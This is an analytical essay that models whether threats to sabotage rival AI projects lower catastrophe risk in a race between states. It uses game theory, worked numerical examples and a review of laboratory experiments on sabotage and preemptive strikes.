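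The threat's effect on total risk depends on seven quantities. The values below are again invented, and the risks are separate from those in the contest model.

| Symbol | Meaning | Example value |
|---|---|---|
| d | chance that the threat deters the rival | 0.6 |
| R0 | catastrophe risk if the rival races | 0.10 |
| R1 | catastrophe risk if the rival holds back | 0.02 |
| f | chance of a mistaken strike on a rival that is holding back | 0.02 |
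| a | chance that the state carries out the threat if the rival races | 0.5 |
| w | chance that a strike leads to war | 0.1 |
| m | chance that a strike stops the project, if there is no war | 0.7 |

If deterrence works, the catastrophe risk is R1 + fw, or 0.022, where fw is the small chance that a false alarm leads to a strike and the strike leads to war.

If deterrence fails, the state may do nothing, and the full risk of R0 remains. If it strikes, there may be a war. If there is no war, the strike either stops the project and leaves a risk of R1, or fails and leaves R0. Weighting the two outcomes of the threat by their probabilities gives

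Total risk = d(R1 + fw) + (1 − d)[aw + a(1 − w)(mR1 + (1 − m)R0) + (1 − a)R0]

With the example values, the part in square brackets is 0.1198, so the total risk is 0.6 × 0.022 + 0.4 × 0.1198, or about 6.1 per cent, compared with 10 per cent without any threat. The threat lowers the total risk as long as it has more than about a 20 per cent chance of deterring the rival.

That margin depends on a threat that the state would be wrong to carry out. If the rival ignores the threat, letting it race means a total risk of 10 per cent, while striking means about 14 per cent: 10 from war and 4 from the remaining accident risk. Even a strike that was certain to stop the project would leave a total risk of nearly 12 per cent. A government that cared only about total risk would back down, and a rival that knew this would ignore the threat. The threat deters only if the rival believes that the government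 assigns w a lower value, or that it fears domination enough to accept the greater danger.

The dilemma goes away if strikes seldom lead to war. With the other values unchanged, a strike lowers total risk when w is below about 5.9 per cent. The threat is then useful even if it deters nobody, because carrying it out also lowers the risk.

### Which numbers matter most

| Value changed | Total risk when d = 0.6 | Chance of deterrence needed to break even |
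|---|---|---|
| None (w = 0.1, m = 0.7) | 6.1% | 0.20 |
| w = 0.02 | 4.5% | none |
| w = 0.2 | 8.1% | 0.47 |
| w = 0.3 | 10.2% | 0.61 |
| w = 0.5 | 14.2% | 0.75 |
| m = 0 | 7.1% | 0.37 |
| m = 0.3 | 6.7% | 0.30 |
| m = 1 | 5.7% | 0.10 |

The chance of war affects total risk much more than the chance of stopping the project does. With d at 0.6, the threat does more harm than good once w passes about 29 per cent. Raising a strike's chance of success from zero to 100 per cent lowers total risk by only 1.4 percentage points.

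The formula understates the effect of m because it treats d as a separate number. In practice, a rival will be harder to deter if it expects that a strike will fail or never happen. With the example values, a rival that ignores the threat has roughly a one-in-three chance of losing its project to a strike, and a government that expected to dominate the world might accept that risk. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay on MAIM, argues that the threat is not credible because neither the United States nor China could carry it out without nuclear weapons. If that is right, a, m and d are all low, and the 60 per cent in the example is far too optimistic.

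The values of w and m may also move together. Quiet methods are less likely to start a war, but they may stop working. *Against racing to AGI* raises the possibility that developers will use AI to secure their systems well enough to reliably prevent cyberattacks. A state that still wanted to stop them would have to consider physical attacks, which might be more likely to succeed and much more likely to start a war.

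People who disagree about how dangerous racing is will also disagree about whether the threat lowers total risk, even if they accept the same figures for war. If racing carried a 4 per cent risk of catastrophe, the threat would need about a 70 per cent chance of working to lower total risk. At 30 per cent, the threat would lower total risk even if it never deterred anyone.

### What the formula leaves out

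The formula describes a single encounter, but a policy of deterrence would have to hold for years. To have a 60 per cent chance of succeeding over a decade, deterrence needs about a 95 per cent chance of succeeding each year. A 2 per cent chance of a mistaken strike each year also adds up to about 18 per cent over ten years, which would raise total risk in the example from 6.1 to about 7.1 per cent.

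A threat can also make the rival's project more dangerous, because a rival that expects an attack may cut safety work to finish before it comes. Suppose this raises the catastrophe risk of an undeterred project from 10 to 15 per cent. The threat would then need about a 40 per cent chance of working, twice as much as before.

Other rivals may appear to comply but continue in secret. If a quarter of the apparently deterred projects did so at the full risk of 10 per cent, total risk would rise from 6.1 to about 7.3 per cent, and nobody would know to strike them. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* argues that stability depends on each side being able to see what the other is doing, as well as being able to sabotage it. States could allow each other some monitoring, which in the formula would reduce mistaken strikes. They could also reduce their AI infrastructure so that a dash for powerful AI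 would take longer, leaving more time to find and stop the project. But information that helps a rival verify restraint may also help it choose targets.

Finally, adding the probabilities treats a war and an AI catastrophe as equally bad. One might be much worse than the other, since a war could be a limited exchange of strikes or a nuclear one, and an AI catastrophe could be anything up to human extinction. If a war were a fifth as bad as the catastrophe, the threat in the example would reduce expected harm even if it deterred no one. If a war were twice as bad, the threat would need about a 48 per cent chance of working to do so. Two governments could therefore agree on every probability in the formula and still disagree about whether to make the threat.

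## Game models of an AI race with sabotage or first strikes

The worked model assumed a probability that a threat would deter the rival. Game theorists try to explain that probability from what each side would gain or lose by each available move. Few of their models of the AI race include sabotage. The others are still useful because they show when rivals would hold back without any threat.

### When sabotage pays whatever the rival does

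Root starts with a game that the United States and China play once. Both economies grow fastest if the two countries cooperate, but each country does better by sabotaging its rival, whatever the rival does, so both commit sabotage. This is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players who each act in their own interest both end up worse off than if they had cooperated.

An example with invented figures, not Root's, shows what a game like this has to assume. Suppose each economy grows by 5 points without sabotage, and sabotage lowers the saboteur's growth by 1 point and the victim's by 3. A state that cared only about its own growth would never commit sabotage, because doing so would always lower that growth. Now suppose the state values each point of its lead over the rival as much as a point of its own growth.

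| | Own growth | Own growth plus lead |
|---|---|---|
| Neither sabotages | 5 | 5 |
| Only this state sabotages | 4 | 6 |
| Only the rival sabotages | 2 | 0 |
| Both sabotage | 1 | 1 |

With the lead included, sabotage is the better choice whatever the rival does. The saboteur gets 6 instead of 5 if the rival abstains, and 1 instead of 0 if the rival also sabotages. Sabotage becomes the better choice in both cases once a point of lead is worth more than half a point of growth. Destroying a rival's work doesn't by itself make the saboteur richer, so sabotage can be better in both cases only if the saboteur gains something else, such as rank or security. That is plausible for two states that each fear domination by the other, but much less so for states that mainly want to trade.

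Root then adds "wonder weapons" that an AGI breakthrough might produce, repeated play, and preemptive strikes, and finds that each makes the rivalry more intense and less stable. The result for repeated play is surprising, because repetition usually helps rivals cooperate. In the example, if each state abstains until the other commits sabotage and then sabotages in every later round, a state that sabotages first gains 1 in that round and loses 4 in each later one. Cooperation can therefore last if the chance of another round is at least 20 per cent.

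If sabotaging a rival that abstains also gave a state a wonder weapon worth 30, cooperation would hold only if the chance of another round were at least about 89 per cent. If the weapon left the victim unable to retaliate, repeating the game would not deter sabotage.

In *Can AGI Rivals Hold Back?* (RAND, 2026), Tobias Sytsma and Alvin Moon find a similar weakness in a model without sabotage. Each state first decides how closely to oversee its own AI industry. Then, in each period until AGI arrives, it complies with an agreement on restraint, races openly or cheats in secret. Fear of catastrophe discourages some cheating, but a state that cheats only to get ahead will stop only if the other side can detect it. Detection deters less as AGI approaches, because little time remains to punish the cheating. A threat to disable a rival's AI project needs less time to work than a threat to withdraw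 future cooperation, but the attack must still come before the project is finished.

When preemptive strikes are possible, a state may also attack because it fears being hit first. A state that would get 5 from peace, 0 from striking first and −10 from being struck does best to strike once it thinks the chance that its rival is about to attack is more than one in three. This can happen even if neither side wants a war. *Who's Driving?* (2025) warns that competition could lead to preemptive strikes before anyone has built AGI, in which case making the technology safe would not be enough to prevent a disaster.

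Root's last version adds existential and systemic risks that accumulate over time, from misuse, misalignment (AI pursuing goals its makers did not intend) or the spread of dangerous systems. These risks could give the two countries a reason to cooperate on nonproliferation, which means keeping such systems out of other hands. In the example, sabotage is worth only 1 to the saboteur, so a small added danger could outweigh it. If each act of sabotage raised the risk of a disaster by half a percentage point, and the disaster meant a loss of 200 for each side, the expected loss of 1 would cancel the gain. If sabotage reduced the danger instead, as in Case A of the worked model, the risk of disaster would make sabotage more attractive.

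### Why ruin drops out of Tan's race

In the race that Tan describes, two states are each able to deploy an AI system worth V, at a cost of I. With probability p the system is safe and the first state to deploy it takes the prize. Otherwise both states lose D. Tan allows the second state a share of the prize but expects that share to be close to zero, so it is left out here. The two payoffs are then

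deploying first: pV − (1 − p)D − I

waiting while the rival deploys: −(1 − p)D

The expected loss from ruin is the same in both lines, so it cancels when a state compares them. Deploying first is better whenever V is greater than I/p. With I = 10, D = 1,000 and p = 0.5, V must exceed 20. If the prize is worth 100, the first to deploy expects to lose 460 and the other expects to lose 500, so both rush. If D were ten times as large, the expected losses would be 4,960 and 5,000, and rushing would still be better by 40.

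Tan contrasts this with a nuclear standoff, in which p is the chance that a first strike destroys the enemy's weapons before they can be used. The payoff for striking has the same form as the payoff for deploying, but a state that waits keeps the peace and gets zero. Striking is then worthwhile only if V is greater than

V* = (I + (1 − p)D)/p

With the same I and D, this threshold is 1,020 at p = 0.5 and 9,100 at p = 0.1. The threshold is higher if the enemy can survive a first strike and hit back, because p is then small. A more destructive war also raises it. If D doubles to 2,000, the thresholds rise to 2,020 and 18,100.

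Tan's AI race differs from the standoff only in that waiting does not avoid the disaster. The Lowy Institute's *Nuclear fallacy* makes the same argument without mathematics, saying that Washington and Beijing both know the technology is unsafe, but each is more afraid of the other getting it first.

### Would a threat of sabotage bring the fear of ruin back?

Tan's race has no sabotage in it, but his payoffs can be extended to test what a credible threat would do. Let h be the chance that the rival holds back if this state does. Waiting then leads to ruin less often, and the threshold for deploying becomes

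V* = (I + h(1 − p)D)/p

| Chance that the rival holds back (h) | Threshold if D = 1,000 | Threshold if D = 2,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (Tan's race) | 20 | 20 |
| 0.1 | 120 | 220 |
| 0.5 | 520 | 1,020 |
| 1 (nuclear standoff) | 1,020 | 2,020 |

Even a small chance that the rival will hold back makes the size of the disaster matter again. So if a threat of sabotage persuaded each side that the other would hold back, it could restore the caution that Tan finds in the nuclear case.

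A threat that only makes deployment harder has a different effect. Suppose each side's sabotage stops the other's attempt with probability m, a stopped attempt ends the race, and a state that waits can expect its rival to try to deploy. The chance of ruin is (1 − m)(1 − p) whichever state makes the attempt, so D cancels again and the threshold is I/((1 − m)p). Sabotage that stops nine attempts in ten raises the threshold from 20 to 200. If the prize is worth 100, each state then does better to wait, even though it expects the other to try. If the prize is worth 1,000, sabotage would have to stop more than 98 per cent of attempts to make waiting the better choice.

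Under punishment, too, the threshold does not depend on D. A penalty of 500 on any state that deploys would raise the threshold to 1,020, as in the nuclear example, however bad the disaster might be. Tan considers a penalty of this kind, in which developers put up money that they forfeit if they deploy a system without independent safety certification. To make them as cautious as a planner who counted both sides' losses, the penalty would have to be 2D, which he accepts nobody could pay. A rival would also have to impose its penalty before the project succeeded, because a state that already dominates the world has little to fear from punishment.

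The first extension also shows that Tan's result depends on what each state expects the other to do. If each were sure that the other would wait, waiting would be best for any prize worth less than 1,020, even without a threat. For prizes between 20 and 1,020, rushing and waiting are both equilibria. Tan finds only the rush because he assumes that the race is already under way. His comparison also leaves out the benefit of a joint delay, which would make the system safer for whoever deployed it, since p rises with the time spent on safety research in his model.

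Fear of ruin can also make a state deploy sooner. Tan finds that a larger D has this effect when a state thinks its own system is safer than its rival's, because it wants to keep the more dangerous system from coming first. With I = 10 and D = 1,000, a state that believes its system is one percentage point more likely to be safe would deploy even if the prize were worth nothing. The same belief would also give a state a motive for sabotage, and both states could hold it at once.

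Closer monitoring would help only for a time. Tan argues that a state which can see that its rival is years from finishing has no need to hurry and can spend longer on safety. Near the end, however, a state that learns it is about to lose may deploy an unfinished system. It might sabotage the leader instead if it could, so the last stage of the race could be dangerous even with reliable monitoring.

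### When restraint needs no threat

The case for threatening sabotage is weaker if rivals would hold back anyway. *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models two identical countries that simultaneously choose between a baseline strategy and an accelerated one, which is faster but gives less priority to reducing risk. Exactly one country develops AGI, and the other gets a smaller benefit from adopting it later. If being first is worth more than the perceived risk of acceleration, the countries tend to accelerate. If the perceived risk is greater than the value of being first, they may still accelerate, but cooperation becomes more stable.

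A numerical example shows why both outcomes are possible in the second case. Suppose A is 100, B is 20, and a country that accelerates alone always wins. The danger of an AGI built in haste lowers each country's payoff by c.

| | c = 30 | c = 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Both choose baseline | 60 | 60 |
| This country accelerates alone | 70 | 50 |
| The rival accelerates alone | −10 | −30 |
| Both accelerate | 30 | 10 |

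When c is 30, each country does better by accelerating whatever its rival does, so both accelerate and get 30 each instead of the 60 each they would get if both stayed at the baseline. A threat could help here if it reduced the expected payoff from accelerating alone by more than 10. When c is 50, neither country wants to accelerate if the other stays at the baseline, so mutual restraint is already an equilibrium. But each would still accelerate if it expected the other to, because holding back alone would leave it with −30 instead of 10.

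In the second case, the rivals lack confidence in each other, and a threat is only one way to deal with that. Michael Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, prefers mutual restraint, assurances and greater resilience to threats of preventive war. Inspections or visible limits on a project might give each side enough confidence at less risk. A threat could even reduce confidence if the rival mistook the preparations behind it for an attack.

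One country always develops AGI in this model, so Abraham and colleagues can compare a safer race with a more dangerous one but cannot represent a pause that works or sabotage that ends the race. Roussel and colleagues allow for a pause. They set the value of a safe victory at 1 and measure the harm from losing control, C, against it. They vary the gap between the two states' abilities, the size of the winner's advantage and the uncertainty about whether superintelligence can be built. Depending on these values, the rivals are in one of four situations. The model doesn't include threats of sabotage, so the last column of the table below adds what such a threat might contribute to each situation.

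| Situation | What the states do | What a threat might add |
|---|---|---|
| Safe Harmony | Both pause, out of self-interest | Little except a risk of war |
| Trust | Both pause or both race, depending on what each expects | Some pressure to pause, though reassurance might do as well |
| Subversion | The leader pauses and the weaker state races | A reason for the weaker state to stop |
| Preemption | Both race | The most, if the threat is credible |

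A simplified calculation shows roughly how large C has to be for pausing to be better than racing. Suppose the two states are equally able, the winner takes everything, and a state that races alone is certain to finish first but runs the model's 15 per cent risk of catastrophe. Racing alone is then worth 0.85 − 0.15C, compared with 0.5 if both pause. Pausing is better if C is more than about 2.3, which means a catastrophe is more than twice as bad as a safe victory is good. If the loser kept half the value of winning, C would only have to exceed about 0.7.

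Roussel and colleagues also find that a pause is harder to sustain between evenly matched states, because each can hope to win by cutting corners. A threat of sabotage would therefore be needed most when the race is close. Moderate uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible makes pausing more attractive. In the Subversion case, the leader has the most reason to threaten sabotage, because it has stopped and fears that the weaker state will catch up. Discussions of MAIM more often involve a trailing state threatening the leader.

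The paper cites growing alarm about AI as evidence that restraint is becoming more likely. In one poll, 64 per cent of Americans said that nobody should develop superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable, and more than 30,000 people signed a 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause on training the most powerful systems. But a government could know that its citizens want a pause and still believe that its rival won't agree to one.

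### Does MAIM have an equilibrium?

One criticism of MAIM is that, unlike nuclear deterrence, it has no Nash equilibrium. A nuclear attack is unmistakable and brings near-certain destruction in return, whereas sabotage may fail or only delay a project. Rivals also differ in how well they can carry out sabotage, and they may disagree about which projects justify it. The criticism includes a game in which each state can develop AI cautiously, pursue superintelligence or attack the other's project. The state that reaches superintelligence may receive an infinite payoff, so pursuing it always beats caution.

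The claim that there is no equilibrium is wrong as stated. John Nash proved that every game with finitely many players and moves, and finite payoffs, has at least one equilibrium if players may choose between moves at random. If pursuing superintelligence were always the best choice, both states pursuing it would be an equilibrium, though a dangerous one. The criticism can support a narrower claim, that no equilibrium has both sides holding back.

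That narrower claim depends on the infinite payoff. The online essay *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* describes a simple arms race that can be used to check this. Building a weapon reduces a state's payoff by 1, and a state that gets the weapon first takes 2 from its rival. If both build, each loses 1.

| | Rival abstains | Rival builds |
|---|---|---|
| State abstains | 0 | −2 |
| State builds | 1 | −1 |

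Building is always better for each state, so both build and end up with −1 each. The essay doesn't consider what happens if each side threatens to sabotage any attempt to build. If sabotage stops an attempt with probability m, a state that builds alone expects 2(1 − m) − 1, which is negative when m is more than one half. If the rival builds, a state that abstains expects to lose 2(1 − m), which for the same values of m is less than the 1 it would lose by building too. Abstaining is therefore the best choice, whatever the rival does, when sabotage works more than half the time.

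The larger the prize, the more reliable sabotage has to be to deter an attempt. If the winner took 100 instead of 2, sabotage would have to stop more than 99 per cent of attempts. If the prize were infinite, any chance of success would make an attempt worthwhile, so this assumption alone rules out deterrence unless sabotage is certain to work. If losing control of AI also counted as an infinite loss, a state could not compare its options.

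The criticism is stronger if it assumes a very large but finite prize. Leaders who thought superintelligence would give them permanent control of the world might accept a 95 per cent chance of failure. Each state would also have to find the other's threat credible, which the worked model showed can be difficult.

*Against racing to AGI* points out that deterrence, if it worked, would have the advantage of slowing both projects, whereas a state that tries to win a race has to speed up its own. But according to the article, MAIM would be dangerously unstable if better security left ballistic attacks as the only threat. The arms-race example cannot capture this change because its m measures only an attack's chance of success, and so is the same for a missile strike and a cyberattack that are equally likely to work.

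### Assumptions the models explain and payoffs they cannot measure

Most of the disagreement between these models comes from what they assume about the rival's response and the source of the danger.

| Model | Result | Assumption that produces it |
|---|---|---|
| Root, first game | Mutual sabotage | A state gains from sabotage whatever its rival does |
| Tan | Both sides rush to deploy | The rival will deploy an equally dangerous system if this state waits |
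| Abraham and colleagues | Restraint can last if the risk outweighs the advantage of being first | Acceleration makes AGI more dangerous for both |
| Roussel and colleagues | Pausing can be in each state's own interest | A state that pauses removes the danger from its own project |

Governments can't learn from the models how large the payoffs are. Abraham and colleagues cite estimates that AI could be worth up to $17.1–25.6 trillion a year to the world economy. But a government deciding whether to race would need to know how much more coming first is worth than coming second. That difference might be small if the technology spread quickly and enormous if the winner could disarm everyone else.

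The figures for the risk of catastrophe are no more reliable. Roussel and colleagues base their 15 per cent risk on surveys of AI researchers. In one survey, between 38 and 51 per cent of respondents, depending on the question, saw at least a 10 per cent chance of an extremely bad outcome. These are opinions about an event that has never happened, and they do not isolate the extra danger caused by a decision to race.

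Governments may also disagree about the payoffs. Abraham and colleagues assume that both countries have the same information and see the same benefits and risks. In the example based on their model, suppose one government expects a loss of 30 from a hasty AGI and the other expects a loss of 50. The first will accelerate whatever the second does. The second would prefer mutual restraint but will also accelerate if it expects the first to, so one optimistic government is enough to start the race.

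In a game like this, a government choosing between racing and restraint may need to know only which outcome is better. If it relies on a threat that might fail, it also needs to know how much better, because a rival will weigh the chance of being stopped against the size of the prize. Sabotage that stops 90 per cent of attempts would be more than enough to deter a rival in the arms race with a prize of 2, but far too little with a prize of 100.

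## Experiments and field data on sabotage and striking first

In the models so far, players care only about their payoffs and calculate them correctly. Experiments can test whether people behave this way. They are especially useful for studying sabotage because saboteurs hide what they do and, as Chowdhury and Gürtler note, almost nobody records sabotage outside sport. In a laboratory, the experimenter sets the prize and sees every attack.

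### Sabotage rises with the prize

*Sabotage in Tournaments* (Harbring and Irlenbusch, 2009) studied 336 students in Bonn and Erfurt, who played 30 rounds in groups of one employer and three workers. In each round, the employer set the total pay and the gap between the best worker's pay and everyone else's. The workers then chose how much effort to make, which raised their own output, and how much sabotage to commit, which lowered the output of both colleagues. Both effort and sabotage cost money, and luck could raise or lower a worker's output by up to 60 units.

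Effort and sabotage both rose with the pay gap, as Lazear had predicted, but less steeply than they would among players who cared only about money. In theory, widening the gap by 100 units should have added about 29 units of effort and 8 of sabotage, but the students added only about 11 and 4. They also committed some sabotage when everybody's pay was equal and none of them could gain by it. This sabotage cost them very little (less than one euro cent for 5.7 units), and the design makes it impossible to tell whether they acted out of spite, confusion or revenge for an earlier round.

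The instructions in the basic version used only neutral labels. In a second version, they used the word "sabotage" for the harmful activity, and in a third, all four players could message each other.

| Average per worker | Neutral wording | Called "sabotage" | Messages allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effort | 34.3 | 35.0 | 43.6 |
| Sabotage, all rounds | 9.5 | 7.1 | 4.4 |
| Sabotage when pay was equal | 5.7 | 2.3 | 1.4 |
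| Sabotage when pay was unequal | 11.0 | 9.9 | 8.2 |

Naming the activity more than halved sabotage when pay was equal, but when pay was unequal the reduction was too small to distinguish from chance. Moral disapproval seems to have restrained people mainly when they had nothing to gain from sabotage.

Messages worked partly because they led employers to change the contest. Employers who could talk to their workers chose equal pay 60 per cent of the time, up from 29 per cent, and got more effort in return. The benefit disappeared in the last round, when no future cooperation was at stake. In RAND's model of an AI race, agreements on restraint similarly become harder to enforce as AGI approaches.

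When the employer doubled total pay, workers put in about nine more units of effort, but higher pay alone did not reduce sabotage. Harbring and Irlenbusch point out that extra effort rewarded the employer and improved a worker's chance of winning, whereas giving up sabotage would have rewarded the employer but lowered that chance.

Some employers seem to have anticipated the problem. Employers chose unequal pay about 85 per cent of the time when sabotage was impossible and 59 per cent when it was possible. In a related experiment by Falk, Fehr and Huffman, one act of sabotage destroyed a rival's entire output. Employers in that experiment also narrowed the pay gap when sabotage was possible.

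There is less support for Konrad's prediction that sabotage fades as the number of rivals grows. In earlier experiments by Harbring and Irlenbusch, the number of contestants had almost no effect. The design may explain this, because Konrad's argument depends on each act of sabotage leaving some rivals unharmed. In the 2009 experiment each act hit every rival, and the earlier experiments may have worked the same way.

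The experiments also differ on whether the prospect of sabotage discourages effort. Carpenter, Matthews and Schirm had participants do real work and let them influence how their rivals' performance was measured. Participants who expected their rivals to sabotage them this way worked less, so much so that competing for a prize lowered effort instead of raising it. In the Bonn and Erfurt experiment, by contrast, effort kept rising with the pay gap even though sabotage rose too. A likely reason is that sabotage there subtracted a fixed amount from a worker's output, so another unit of effort still counted in full, whereas a hostile assessor can give no credit for extra work.

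### Evidence from workplaces and sport

Field studies have found similar results, though they measure sabotage less directly. Drago and Garvey (1998) surveyed Australian employees and found that they helped each other less when their pay depended on how they compared with colleagues. Withholding help resembles sabotage but is milder. The study also relied on a questionnaire about a sensitive subject, and workplace culture could have influenced the answers.

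Garicano and Palacios-Huerta studied a football rule change that made a win worth three points, increasing the reward for winning over not winning. They counted forwards and shots on goal as signs of effort, and defenders and yellow cards as signs of sabotage. To separate the rule's effect from other changes in the game, they compared how the same teams played in another competition where the rewards had not changed. Signs of both effort and sabotage tended to increase under the new rule. But a yellow card can follow a clumsy tackle, and adding a defender is a legitimate tactic, so the study is better evidence of a more destructive style of play than of deliberate sabotage.

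Chowdhury and Gürtler cite further sports studies, including one on judo by Balafoutas, Lindner and Sutter and one on handicap contests by Brown and Chowdhury, as evidence that real contestants sabotage each other. A handicap burdens stronger competitors to make the result less certain. Brown and Chowdhury call sabotage a hidden peril of such policies, which is consistent with the theoretical result that damaging a rival benefits a contestant most when the contest is close. All these contests have referees and penalties that a race between states would lack.

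### Striking first with nothing to win

In the studies above, people attacked rivals mainly to win a prize. Psychologists and economists have also designed games with no prize, in which the only sensible reason to attack is fear of being attacked.

The simplest experiment is the preemptive strike game, which Simunovic, Mifune and Yamagishi introduced in *Preemptive strike* (2013). Two strangers each receive 1,500 yen, and either can press a button within 60 seconds. The first to press pays 100 yen, and the other player loses 1,000 yen and can no longer strike back. If neither presses, both keep all their money. Almost half the players pressed, nearly all of them within the first second. When the other player had no button, only one person in 26 pressed. Spite therefore explains few of the attacks, and most of the rest were probably made out of fear.

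In this game, fear of being attacked can lead enough players to press that pressing becomes the better choice. If two players who both press are equally likely to be faster, pressing pays 1,400 yen against someone who waits and an average of 950 against someone who presses. Waiting pays 1,500 and 500 respectively. Pressing is therefore better once the chance of being attacked exceeds 100/550, or about 18 per cent. If half of all players pressed, those who pressed could expect 1,175 yen and those who waited only 1,000.

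Later experiments used different amounts of money. In *Preemptive Striking in Individual and Group Conflict*, Mifune, Hizen and colleagues (2016) gave players 500 yen and set the victim's loss at 400 yen. *Intergroup Biases in Fear-induced Aggression* (2017) reports a version with 176 students, who started with 1,000 yen and could lose half of it.

| Experiment | Victim's loss, as a share of the starting sum | Chance of attack above which pressing pays | Share who pressed |
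|---|---|---|---|
| Simunovic and colleagues | 67% | 18% | almost half |
| Mifune and colleagues, one against one | 80% | 40% | about 40% |
| *Intergroup Biases in Fear-induced Aggression* | 50% | 33% | 19% |

The third column assumes that players care only about their average winnings, and it does not explain the results well. Pressing was hardest to justify in the second experiment, yet about twice as many people pressed there as in the third. The share of their money that players could lose explains the results better. People seem to have attacked less when being struck would have left them with half their money, though with only three experiments, other differences between them could also be responsible. In the third experiment, so few people attacked that attacking out of fear was a mistake, since waiting was worth about 904 yen on average and pressing about 861.

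Players can still fear being attacked when they interact repeatedly. *Trust on the brink of Armageddon* (Abbink and de Haan, 2014) describes a game in which two players earn money over many rounds. Either can wipe out the other's savings and most of the other's future income, after which the victim can no longer strike. Abbink and de Haan found that players did not strike out of pure nastiness but strongly feared that others would. In some conditions, up to 80 per cent of players struck. Mutual trust reduced hostility considerably.

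### When the victim can hit back

These games do not test whether the power to retaliate prevents attacks, because a first strike disarms the victim. Abbink, Dong and Huang (2019), in *Arms Races and Conflict*, added that power in an experiment with 228 students at Monash University in Australia. Each pair played 13 rounds. In each of the first 12, a player earned a few dollars, could buy one weapon for a dollar, and could pay $1.50 to strike. If the attacker had more weapons, the victim lost all their earnings and 90 per cent of their later income. If the two had equal numbers, the strike ruined both. An attacker with fewer weapons ruined only themselves. Players who cared only about money would have bought no weapons and never struck, since striking brought no reward.

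| Version | Pairs in which someone struck | Average spent on weapons per player |
|---|---|---|
| Each sees the other's weapons | 13 of 29 (45%) | $7.22 |
| Weapons hidden | 3 of 29 (10%) | $7.60 |
| Visible, one player starts half a weapon ahead | 21 of 30 (70%) | $2.43 |
| The same, with trade | 7 of 26 (27%) | $3.27 |

When weapons were visible and both players started with none, nobody struck an equally armed opponent. In 12 of the 29 pairs, both players bought a weapon at every opportunity, spending $12 each, and neither struck. In the other 17, one player fell behind at some point, and 13 of these pairs ended in a strike, usually as soon as the gap opened. Cautious people may have been more likely both to keep up and to refrain from striking, so this comparison alone does not prove that the threat of retaliation prevented strikes. The version in which the experimenters gave one player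 a head start is better evidence because the players did not choose the imbalance.

Fear can't explain every strike, because three of the 13 in the first version came in the last round, when the attacker had no future rounds to protect.

A large lead was safer than a small one. Of the 21 strikes in the version with a head start, 15 happened when the players were only half a weapon apart, so a single purchase could have reversed their positions. In seven of the nine pairs that stayed at peace, one player led by at least one and a half weapons. Some leaders seem to have applied a kind of red line, sparing the weaker player as long as that player did not arm. Five of the eight leaders who struck after a delay did so after the weaker player had bought at least one weapon. But players could not announce such a rule, so the experiment provides little evidence about explicit threats.

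Hiding the weapons made strikes much rarer. In 16 pairs one player was ahead at some point without knowing it, and none of these pairs had a strike. An attacker who could not see the other's weapons risked ruining both players or only themselves. All three strikes ruined both players, and one of the attackers later said it had been a mistake. These results are compatible with the argument that stability in an AI race depends on each side being able to see what the other is doing. The players hid their ability to retaliate, which may discourage an attack. In an AI race the main question is usually how close a rival is to finishing its project, and secrecy about that may encourage an attack.

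Abbink and colleagues conclude that trade also reduced conflict, but did not reduce spending on weapons. In the version with trade, the two players could divide $7 in each round if they agreed on the shares, and received only their usual earnings if they did not. A strike permanently ended the bargaining.

Mutual vulnerability therefore frightened people when a first strike disarmed the victim, but calmed them when the victim could still retaliate. Sabotage of an AI project could create either situation. A state that lost its data centres would still have its armed forces and could retaliate. But a state that expected a rival's superintelligence to disarm it would be closer to the players with the buttons, who could be disarmed by a first strike.

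### Fighting a rival before it grows stronger

The games above concern fear of an immediate attack. *The Dark Side of the Future* (Tingley, 2011) tested the commitment problem, in which a state fights now because a rising rival can't credibly promise restraint later. In each period, two players divide a resource worth 1. Player A proposes a split. If player B rejects it, each loses 0.2 and a lottery gives one of them the whole resource for the rest of the game. A's chance of winning the lottery is 30 per cent in the first period and 70 per cent in every later one, so B has the advantage only in the first period.

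Tingley changed only the chance that the game would continue for another period. When that chance is 70 per cent, fighting at once is worth about 2.13 to B. If B makes peace, it can expect later offers worth only about 0.56 in total. Even if A gave up the entire resource in the first period, B would get no more than 1.56, so B should fight. When the chance of another period is 30 per cent, B's weakness matters less. Fighting is worth 0.8, and a first offer of 0.73 is enough to persuade B not to fight.

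Thirty-six students played each version. Once they had some experience, players in B's position rejected 63 per cent of first offers in the long game and 51 per cent in the short one. The difference was in the predicted direction but could be due to chance (p = 0.08). Almost everyone rejected offers of less than half. When those are excluded, the difference is clearer, with rejection rates of 61 and 45 per cent. The commitment problem therefore seems to have made fighting more likely, but it does not explain why people fought so often in the short game, where a deal that suited both sides was available. B fought for money as well as safety, and nobody could retaliate after the lottery.

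*Preventive Wars* (Abbink, Dong and Huang, 2022) studied a similar bargaining game with two stages. Wars were less common when the shift in power was smaller, when the rising side could bind itself to a promise, when players could communicate, and when they interacted repeatedly. The result on repeated interaction seems to conflict with Tingley's, probably because the two experiments tested different things. A longer game in Tingley's design means more time at the mercy of a stronger rival, whereas repeating a whole bargaining game lets players build trust and reward restraint. A state that expected a rival's superintelligence to dominate it permanently would face something closer to Tingley's long game.

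### From students to states

Governments decide in groups, after discussion. Mifune and colleagues tested whether that makes a difference by having individuals and groups of three play the preemptive strike game, with five minutes to decide. Discussion did not make groups more peaceful than individuals. Two groups facing each other attacked about as often as two individuals did, and groups facing a single person attacked about twice as often, possibly because a group had more to lose, since a strike cost each of its three members 400 yen. The researchers had expected people to attack more when facing a group.

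The kind of group may also matter. *Preemptive Strikes or not* (Song, 2023) describes three experiments on group conflict. In the first, the threat of attack made people fearful but did not change their behavior. In the other two, which made the groups more realistic by adding punishments or leaders, people tended to attack preemptively.

National rivalry can also add to fear. When experimenters divided players by their taste in paintings, players attacked members of the other group no more often than members of their own. In *How Defensive Aggression Contributes to Great Power Conflict*, Gries had 320 students from the United States, China and Japan play the game. The Chinese and Japanese students attacked each other and the Americans more often than they attacked their compatriots. The history between nations may explain the difference, since groups based on taste in paintings have none.

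The effect of higher stakes is harder to predict. The students in Bonn and Erfurt earned about 19 euros on average, and those at Monash about 31 Australian dollars. Larger losses might make people more afraid of being struck, as the preemptive strike games suggest, but also more afraid of retaliation.

In the first-strike games, each player has only one opponent, so a victim knows who attacked. But a state whose AI project failed might not know whether the cause was sabotage or an accident, or which rival was responsible. The restraint that equally armed players showed in Abbink and colleagues' experiment is therefore better evidence about open attacks than about covert ones.

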